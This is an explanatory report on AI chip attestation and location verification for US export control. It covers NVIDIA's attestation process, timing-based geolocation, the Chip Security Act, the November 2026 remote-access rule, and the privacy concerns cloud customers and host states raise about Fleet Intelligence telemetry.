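# Acceptance of AI chip attestation by cloud customers and host states

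## What AI chips can report, and to whom

In AI chip attestation, an AI processor produces a signed statement of its identity and configuration that others can check remotely. NVIDIA, the American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the AI chip market, already sells hardware that can do this. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, above all to China, and has trouble tracking them after they are sold. Several proposals would have chips abroad send their signed evidence, together with a rough location, to the chip maker or to the government that licensed the export. Companies that rent computing power worry that such reports would expose their work, and some governments object to a foreign state observing data centres on their soil. The strength of those objections depends a good deal on what the reports contain, who receives them, and whether a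 chip could prove the one fact a licence requires while revealing little else.

The chip maker designs the chip and issues its keys. An operator runs the data centre, controls the chips day to day and rents them to cloud customers, which may be companies, laboratories or public bodies. The host state is the government of the country where the data centre is located. The exporter state is the government whose export law covers the chip. This is usually the United States, acting through the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

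### From a key in the silicon to a pass or fail

Attestation was originally meant to reassure customers. NVIDIA describes it as a way to confirm that hardware is genuine and properly isolated before anyone processes sensitive data on it. The customer requests attestation to check on an operator it doesn't fully trust. Export control would use the same mechanism, but someone other than the customer would request the attestation.

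The usual names for the roles in attestation come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, distinguish an attester, which produces evidence about itself, from a verifier, which compares the evidence with expected values, and a "relying party", or more plainly a recipient, which acts on the result. One organisation can be both verifier and recipient.

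On an NVIDIA GPU the sequence runs roughly as follows, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the company's hardware:

1. At manufacture, NVIDIA fixes a unique secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for it. A chain of certificates connects the chip to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself.
2. When the chip starts, permanent start-up code loads the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and checks that it is genuine. The chip then combines its secret with measurements of the firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a piece of software, which comes out differently if anyone has changed the software.
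3. The verifier fetches the certificates, checks each signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier then requests a report. The chip returns 64 records, each with the hash of some component or setting, and signs the whole with the attestation key. The report also includes a random number that the requester supplied, so an operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
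5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the report. A mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state, and the verifier passes a success or a failure to the recipient.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the field list for attestation results, covers the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure start-up is on, whether debugging is enabled, and whether the measurements matched. An optional field lists the chip's connections to the switches that join GPUs together. The list has no field for the chip's location, the job it is running or the customer who rents it.

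NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a choice between a local verifier and a remote service that NVIDIA operates. Using the remote service sends the evidence itself to NVIDIA. A local verifier keeps the report on site but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and its list of revoked certificates, so NVIDIA can probably tell that somebody is checking a chip. Intel documents a setup with two independent verifiers, its own and NVIDIA's, but NVIDIA's service still appraises the GPU.

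This dependence matters because the verifier and the recipient need different amounts of information. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a draft for the same task force, argue that a verifier must see enough detail to make the comparison. Rules can limit and audit that disclosure but generally cannot remove it. A recipient often needs only the verdict. The draft also does not assume, as earlier work did almost without comment, that whoever asks for attestation is honest. A verifier or recipient could use the protocol coercively to extract information that the other side would not have volunteered.

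### Location from timed replies

Since the standard report has no location in it, finding the chip takes a separate measurement. A server at a known place, known as a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the arithmetic. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them going one way:

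200 km per millisecond × (10 ÷ 2) milliseconds = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an operator can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one proves very little and does not show that the chip is in a barred country. An honest operator who wants to prove that a chip is not in China needs a landmark close enough to the chip that the circle of possible locations stays entirely outside the Chinese border. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, so a landmark in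 one can rule out the other only if the reply arrives in under 3 milliseconds. For Seoul and Qingdao, which are about 600 km apart, the limit is 6 milliseconds.

A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in case a cheat has a radio or satellite link that is faster than fibre. The 10-millisecond circle then grows to 1,500 km. No signal can travel faster than this, but IAPS warns from modest trials with real data that honest chips might fail the stricter test more than half the time. Dense landmarks allow tighter estimates, with median errors that can fall below 10 km. These estimates rely on assumptions about normal network delay, which may not hold for a private fibre line without congestion.

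Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it misses any diversion during shipping or storage. They estimate that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and they expect chip makers to run it and BIS to periodically ask exporters or end users to start a check. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and NVIDIA is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. So under the most likely design, an American company would receive the location of a chip in Malaysia or the Gulf before the American government did.

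An operator can decline to answer. In one paper, IAPS stresses that timed replies let owners make checkable claims and do not permit invasive, one-sided monitoring. But the paper also lists chips that stop reporting among those a regulator should investigate.

### A ladder of disclosure

A recipient of a chip's report might learn anything from a single yes or no to the customer's own data. Attestation reveals less of this information than the public debate tends to assume.

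| What the recipient learns | What attestation supplies | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chip is in a permitted region | Proof of which chip replied | Timed replies to landmark servers |
| Which chips there are, and how many | A unique identifier for each chip that reports | A registry, to notice the chips that do not report |
| Software state | Driver and firmware versions, and whether they match the reference values | Nothing |
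| Telemetry (power draw, utilisation, errors) | Nothing | Monitoring software on the host machine, or new counters on the chip |
| The customer's identity | Nothing | The operator's customer records |
| The content of the work | Nothing about data or models | Access to data, code or model weights |

In practice, the levels of disclosure overlap. The lowest is a yes-or-no answer on region, but the verifier has to know which chip signed it, and under present designs the chip's unique identifier can travel with the answer. Ounsworth and Tschofenig treat stable identifiers as sensitive because they let a recipient link one report to the next. An agency that received a daily "yes" from 20,000 numbered chips at one site would also learn the size of the cluster and notice when it grew. Reporting software state creates a security risk as well, because an attacker can use a list of firmware versions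 to choose which known flaws to try.

Telemetry can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. NVIDIA gathers it through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that works only if someone installs its software on the host machine. Operators also collect much the same data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, power draw, network layout and bandwidth among the records that cloud companies already keep for billing and fraud detection. Classifiers using such signals have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The users in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their workloads. Still, a recipient of detailed telemetry could often tell a training run from other work without seeing the code.

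An auditor could also estimate the size of the run with Avellar and Grunewald's formula, which multiplies peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips. A thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, would perform about 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Linking this figure to a named customer requires the operator's allocation logs and billing records, which chips cannot attest to. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits "relatively invasive" and timed location checks "not invasive", and most of the difference comes from those records.

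Hardware can block access most firmly at the top level, where an operator could read the data and code themselves. An operator's administrators can normally read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential computing uses hardware to hide data and code from the operator while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that it protects prompts, outputs and model weights in GPU memory and on the links between processors, including those that join several GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that a hostile operator could still read most of the metadata around certain encrypted commands, and that large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which gives some indication of how much data is moving.

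### Who sees what by default

The operator sees the most. It knows where the chips are, how many it has, what software they run, how heavily they are used and who is paying. It can also access the customer's workload unless the customer uses confidential computing. A cloud customer sees its own workload and can ask for attestation of the chips it rents, but it normally can't see the rest of the building.

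The chip maker controls the keys but has incomplete information about its chips and their owners. It sees the evidence that people send to its remote verifier and the telemetry of owners who enrol in its monitoring service. Its sales records may not name a chip's present owner, because NVIDIA sells partly through server builders and distributors, with a scattered network of resellers further down the chain.

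By default, the exporter state receives paperwork but no live signal from the chips. BIS holds licence applications and export filings that list quantities and named end users, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these record cumulative shipments, which don't show what is on site today. Only a special class of pre-approved data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The protocol gives the host state no role. The state can license the data center, inspect it and compel the operator under its own law, but the signed reports pass between the chip, the verifier and the recipient, and neither the verifier nor the recipient has to be the local government. If chips reported to the US government, the United States could have a more current count of the advanced chips in a country than that country's own ministries have.

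### Degrees of acceptance

A customer or state that faces a request for disclosure can respond in four ways. It can refuse, for example by forbidding operators to send the reports or by switching to a provider that sends none. It can comply under compulsion, accepting the terms as they stand because the chips are not available without them. It can bargain, accepting some disclosure after changing the terms or getting something in return. Or it can volunteer, disclosing when no rule or seller requires it. Compulsion and volunteering can look identical from outside, with the same software sending the same data. The difference is whether the party would keep disclosing if the requirement lapsed.

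Each grade applies to a particular rung and recipient. An operator might willingly send error rates to NVIDIA, which can help it find failing chips, but fight a demand to send the same figures to BIS. So asking whether a party accepts attestation is too coarse unless the question specifies both the rung and the recipient.

Public statements are weak evidence of where a party stands. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes Representative Bill Foster recalling that NVIDIA's staff said in technical discussions,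 "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster cosponsored the bill. He says that NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not publicly confirm his account. But NVIDIA is building location software, which is more consistent with Foster's account than with the association's letter.

Governments and cloud companies have similar reasons to say one thing and do another. For example, a minister may denounce foreign monitoring while a state-backed operator signs a licence that provides for it. Signed terms and installed software are therefore better evidence of acceptance than speeches, although a signature does not show how freely the signatory agreed.

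## The case for requiring disclosure

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want location checks on exported AI chips, as do IAPS and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They argue that smugglers move large numbers of AI chips to China and other barred countries, and that the United States has too few export officials to find them by visiting data centres. A timed location check would help find the chips and would reveal less than operators already record about their own business. It would also allow more trade, because a government that can check where chips end up can safely approve more sales. The claims about smuggling matter most to Washington. Cloud customers and host states have more reason to care about the privacy they would give up and the additional chip sales they would get.

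### Smuggling and the shortage of inspectors

Some known smuggling cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a *New York Times* investigation that found a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a delivery of chips worth more than $100 million. It also cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved over 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If those chips had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% utilisation, that single deal would supply enough computing power to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in about five weeks.

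*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown. This makes it hard to judge whether the problem justifies a duty on every honest buyer. Advocates can reply that the volume is unknown partly because nobody checks. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

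The shortage of inspectors is less controversial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, and the supply chains it has to follow run through many countries and companies. American officials have already gone beyond paperwork by secretly putting location trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. Trackers work while chips are in transit, when timed checks cannot. They also mean that a host state that refuses open checks may still be observed covertly.

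None of this shows that the chips must do the reporting, since Congress could pay for more inspectors instead. The argument for using chips is mostly about scale.

### Timed checks, with inspectors to follow up

CSET compared ways of locating chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found timed replies to landmark servers and physical inspections the most feasible. It judged timed checks more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections. Timed checks also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows, so CSET would use them routinely and send inspectors to investigate leads. A slow reply does not establish where a chip is, so someone then has to inspect in person.

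CSET is less enthusiastic about location checks than the campaigners. It expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial", but warns that their significant shortcomings have had too little attention. IAPS had earlier judged software-only checks relatively cheap. That seems right for the landmark network, which Avellar and Grunewald priced at no more than $12.5 million a year, but a working system also needs people to record where each chip belongs and follow up on those that fail the check.

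If policymakers go ahead, CSET would let each responsible company choose its own method at first, so that industry can test several. BIS could later mandate whichever works best or keep the choice open. CSET also wants a single body to know each chip's intended location and to report any chip that is somewhere else, even after several resales. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

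A third party could withhold the raw replies from both NVIDIA and the American government, which ought to make the checks easier to accept. But the exporting state would still choose who runs the servers, and the scheme depends on a central list of where every chip is supposed to be.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That August, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a version to attach to the annual defence bill. His version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), would have required every covered chip to permit location verification.

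The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026, and the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly opposed it that month. In late June, Huizenga (2026) offered a longer and more flexible text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Fact to verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
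| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report a chip in the wrong place or with the wrong user, and any tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that the chip is not in a barred country, after reasonable time to repair the mechanism |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Foreign data laws | No provision | Commerce must explain how the rules apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and be flexible |

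A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Commerce Department names. The change in the first row is important for privacy because the August draft called for a chip's location, while the June text calls only for establishing whether the chip has gone somewhere forbidden, which can be answered yes or no.

Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. It could accept any of four methods:

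1. periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
2. periodic confirmation by a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
3. timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
4. any other mechanism that shows "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

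The bill calls the second method an attestation, but the statement comes from a company and is not signed by a chip. This method requires continuous and secure control of the hardware, so American cloud companies could use it most easily. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A local operator in Malaysia might therefore have to answer timed checks while an American competitor nearby submitted a form.

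In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal experience, but the objection is sound. Hosts would readily accept a scheme that relied only on scheduled visits, but smugglers could evade it fairly easily.

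Supporters can tell foreign buyers that the bill contains no kill switch. Nothing in the June text "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. Nor may the text be construed to direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. However, this clause does not forbid Commerce to require these features, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. Commerce could also waive the bill's requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

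The Chip Security Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Newsroom America reported that in mid-November senators were considering three chip-security bills for inclusion, including the Chip Security Act. Negotiators were expected to release the final defence text in December 2026. At the start of that month, the Chip Security Act was still a proposal, and its wording could change.

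### How much a location check gives away

The Center for AI Safety maintains that timed checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is largely correct for the signal itself, since a timed reply contains none of the customer's work and operators already log far more sensitive information for billing. But those records stay with the operator, so a foreign government that learned even a small part of them would gain new information.

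The bill would also let Commerce collect more than the signal. Both of Huizenga's texts let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip. The June version lets it demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing one. IAPS likewise recommends combining timed checks with a central chip registry. A regulator with such a record would know who holds the chips and roughly how many are at each site, which is much more than whether a chip is in a given region. The June text tells Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only when it develops the later, enhanced mechanisms. Even if a chip's design met the bill's main requirement while revealing very little, Commerce could still build the fuller record.

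The opposite complaint is that location reveals too little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster whose controller has ties to China, with the same coordinates in either case. This is a serious problem for the advocates, because the features that make a location check easy to accept also limit what it can detect.

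Tech Policy Press's further objection, that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, looks weaker than it did. The bill asks for a periodic check, not continuous tracking, and Representative Foster's account of NVIDIA's private view goes further than anything the company has said in public. The sponsors were already saying that the technology existed when they introduced the bill in 2025.

### Sales in exchange for checks

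For a host state, the most attractive argument for disclosure is the promise of more chips. The Center for AI Safety argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and let many of the chips leak. Checks would let BIS approve more exports with less leakage. Huizenga's 2025 draft also suggested that verification could allow more countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments".

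The legal commitment is weaker. The June text requires Commerce to send Congress any recommendations it has for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms, but it does not require Commerce to approve any additional sales.

There is some evidence that assurances can make sales possible. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions on certain chip exports to China. The recipient had to screen its customers rigorously to stop unauthorised remote access, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. But these assurances concerned customers and quantities, and the rule did not require the chips to report anything.

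The Commerce Department's most recent rule is evidence against the claim that verification allows sales. In November 2026 it imposed new licence requirements on five countries, with an exemption if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian operator could not qualify by volunteering location data. Washington could plausibly allow sales in return for verification, but the promise would depend on each administration keeping it. The licences that the Gulf states obtained are a closer test of this bargain.

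### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The November rule addresses the weakness in the Singapore example. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced NVIDIA chip could still rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International and similar firms used billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Those chips would have passed a location check because they were where they were supposed to be.

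American export law had long permitted this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which treated supplying cloud computing capacity as outside the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, with public comments open until January.

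A seller now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to:

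12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that share resources over a network. The rule also covers operators that start renting to such companies after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sellers also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the American-headquarters exemption applies.

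The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking and has to question the operator about its tenants. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns each tenant and add up how much computing power the restricted ones use. Chip attestation provides none of this information, so the operator has to get it from its own contracts and records. Companies hold the information first, but BIS is likely to see much of it when they apply for licences or when it investigates them.

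Host governments also face pressure. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system among the possible consequences.

The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know what kind of work its customer is doing and may have to show evidence of it. The rule can therefore require an operator to learn more about a customer's business than a timed location check would reveal, even without any reporting from the chip.

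## Why cloud customers and operators object

Cloud customers and operators have different reasons to dislike chips that report to outsiders. A customer fears that somebody will work out what it is building. An operator fears losing that customer, answering to regulators for whatever the records show, and running extra software that an attacker could exploit. An operator may also welcome a report that its customer opposes.

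### Sizing a training run from the outside

Suppose a laboratory rents 8,192 H100-class chips and trains a language model on them for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. An observer who knows this, and estimates that the chips run at 40% of their peak, can apply Avellar and Grunewald's formula without reading any of the laboratory's data:

8,192 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations

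Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Dividing by six gives:

parameters × tokens ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

The observer knows only the product of parameters and training tokens, which fits a small model trained on more text as well as a large model trained on less. But developers rarely use fewer than about 20 tokens per parameter, because below that ratio a smaller model trained on more text would usually perform better for the same amount of computation. At exactly 20, the model would have about 265 billion parameters, a rough upper limit, and 5.3 trillion training tokens. If the observer believes the laboratory has at most 30 trillion usable tokens, the lower limit is about 47 billion parameters.

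The upper limit varies with the square root of utilisation, so misjudging utilisation by a quarter moves the limit by only about an eighth. Other assumptions matter more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those, so the full model could be several times larger. The chips are also about twice as fast if the laboratory trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An ordinary utilisation counter measures how often a chip was busy rather than how much arithmetic it did, so it can read nearly 100% on a chip working at 40% of its peak. The observer therefore needs finer profiling counters or a good guess.

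Even a rough range would interest a competitor, especially if it came with dates. Minute-by-minute power readings could show when the run began, how often it crashed and when it ended, perhaps months before the laboratory announced anything. A regulator could see that six more days would take the run past the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Confidential computing does not solve this, because an operator can still measure how much power a machine draws.

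A timed location check on the same cluster would reveal far less. If 8,192 chips of a known type respond from one site, the recipient can calculate that they could perform at most about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The check would not show how much of that capacity was used or for what purpose. The chips could be training one large model, running a chatbot, serving a hundred small tenants or standing idle.

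The location itself is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. IAPS's figures for dense landmark networks are more optimistic. A check that returned only "not in a barred country", with no chip identifiers, would give the recipient less detail than timing can provide.

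Telemetry should be the main concern for customers who want to keep their work private. The tool that NVIDIA has chosen for checking location also collects telemetry.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is free. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each host machine, and the agent streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The timings below are the defaults in NVIDIA's *Configuration*, and the last column lists what a curious recipient could infer.

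| What the agent sends | How often | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors | Every minute | When a job starts, stalls and ends, and how hard it works the chips |
| The host machine's processor, memory, disk and network use | Every minute | Which machines are working in step on one job |
| An inventory of hardware and software | Every hour | The size of the cluster and any outdated software |
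| Signed attestation evidence | Every 24 hours | Whether each chip is genuine and its firmware unmodified |

NVIDIA says the agent is read-only and collects only machine telemetry and state data, so it should not send prompts, code or model weights. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, it can read a machine's permanent identifier and its network interfaces. If the laboratory's 8,192 chips were installed eight to a machine, the agents, reporting once a minute, would send about 44 million reports over the 30 days. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives the service's data retention period as 365 days unless the operator changes the setting. NVIDIA's *Inventory* describes a dashboard that plots utilisation, temperature and power for each machine.

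The attestation evidence goes to NVIDIA's remote verifier, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. This setup therefore lacks the privacy advantage of a local verifier.

NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can check what the program sends. What NVIDIA does with the data afterwards is harder to check in the same way, because NVIDIA manages the cloud service. The company says it will continuously collect anonymous fault signals from all installations to build models that predict failures.

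The service supports Hopper chips, which include the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on the newer two. The H100s in the example would therefore send the telemetry that could expose the customer, without signed evidence that could prove which chips they were. Even on the newer chips, the service's attestation does not cover machines in confidential-computing mode, the mode a secretive customer would want.

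It is less clear how the tool establishes location. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the operator labels each machine with a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country, so a smuggler could supply a false label. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised places. That would be much stronger evidence, but NVIDIA's announcement of the requirement gives no details of the method.

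Operators have been able to switch off individual readings in the agent, withhold all the metrics, lengthen the interval to a day, write the data to local files or unenrol. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations turns off the profiling counters, the readings most useful for estimating the size of a training run. But these settings date from when the service was optional, and NVIDIA has not said which of them operators may use once it is compulsory. If operators could send only the inventory and the attestation evidence, NVIDIA would learn very little about a customer's work from the service.

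### From an optional service to a requirement

In December 2025 NVIDIA described the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware or kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the software could still detect the chips' location. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

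Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, after two cloud operators, Lambda and IREN, had tried early versions. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. A provider could still decline, but it would not have that status.

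On 30 November NVIDIA announced it would require the tool for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning non-US companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. NVIDIA presented the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

The timing suggests political pressure. BIS had issued its remote-access rule two weeks earlier, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify on export controls before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. NVIDIA was using its terms of business to impose roughly what Congress was still debating in the Chip Security Act, and operators had no formal chance to comment.

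NVIDIA left out much of what operators need to know. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no consequence for refusing. NVIDIA also didn't say whether BIS will receive data outside audits, which is the omission customers should care about most. An auditor would learn little about anyone's work from a list of chips and their locations, but could reconstruct the training run above from a year of telemetry.

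The telemetry does not name the tenant, but NVIDIA may soon get the names from neoclouds. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips. NVIDIA declined to comment. If the report is right, NVIDIA could match a customer to a cluster and then estimate the size of the customer's model. It might not do this, but the customer would have to trust it not to.

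### What operators stand to lose

The new requirement applies only to operators outside the United States. Customers who dislike it can avoid it by renting from an American neocloud or one of the large general cloud companies. The risk of losing these customers is probably the operators' best commercial argument, since it doesn't depend on anyone misusing the data. A Malaysian operator would lose business if its customers merely believed a competitor in Texas was more private.

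Operators may also have to rewrite contracts. The agent runs on the host machine, and some customers rent whole machines and install their own operating systems. These customers would have to run the agent themselves or let the operator run it. An operator that has already promised confidentiality could break that promise by sending utilisation data to NVIDIA, and data-transfer laws may also restrict the transfer.

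Operators may not want NVIDIA to receive this information, because the company runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud and decides which neoclouds get chips while demand exceeds supply. An operator whose dashboard shows thousands of idle GPUs might reasonably fear that NVIDIA will allocate it fewer chips next year. Using a neutral third party instead, as CSET recommends for the landmark servers, would remove that particular worry.

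Liability is another objection. American export law defines knowledge broadly, so an operator whose records show that a rack has stopped reporting will find it hard to claim ignorance. But agents also stop reporting for ordinary reasons, including the expired credentials, proxy settings and temporary server failures covered in NVIDIA's troubleshooting notes. Someone reading the records later could mistake any of these for diversion.

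An honest operator can protect itself by using the same records to show an auditor that its chips are where they should be. How much this helps depends on whether BIS accepts the records. NVIDIA says it will continue its own checks at customers' sites, so for now the tool supplements physical inspection.

Some operators may object more to the requirements they expect next than to the present one. Fleet Intelligence went from opt-in to compulsory within a year. Representative Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect.

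### Security and cost

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called chip tracking untested and potentially infeasible. Two months later, its member NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available. The company's decision to make the tool compulsory makes the claim of infeasibility look weak. The claim that tracking is untested is easier to defend, because the GPUs enrolled so far mostly belong to operators who had no reason to deceive the service. Their enrollment provides little evidence of how the service would perform against a smuggler.

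The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, makes a more detailed case against the original Chip Security Act. Chip makers would sell the same chips in America and allied countries, so anyone who found a flaw in the location mechanism could learn where sensitive government, military and business systems were. The group warns that, in the worst case, an attacker could use the mechanism to disrupt or disable the chips. It adds that older chips might keep their vulnerabilities long after the rules had changed.

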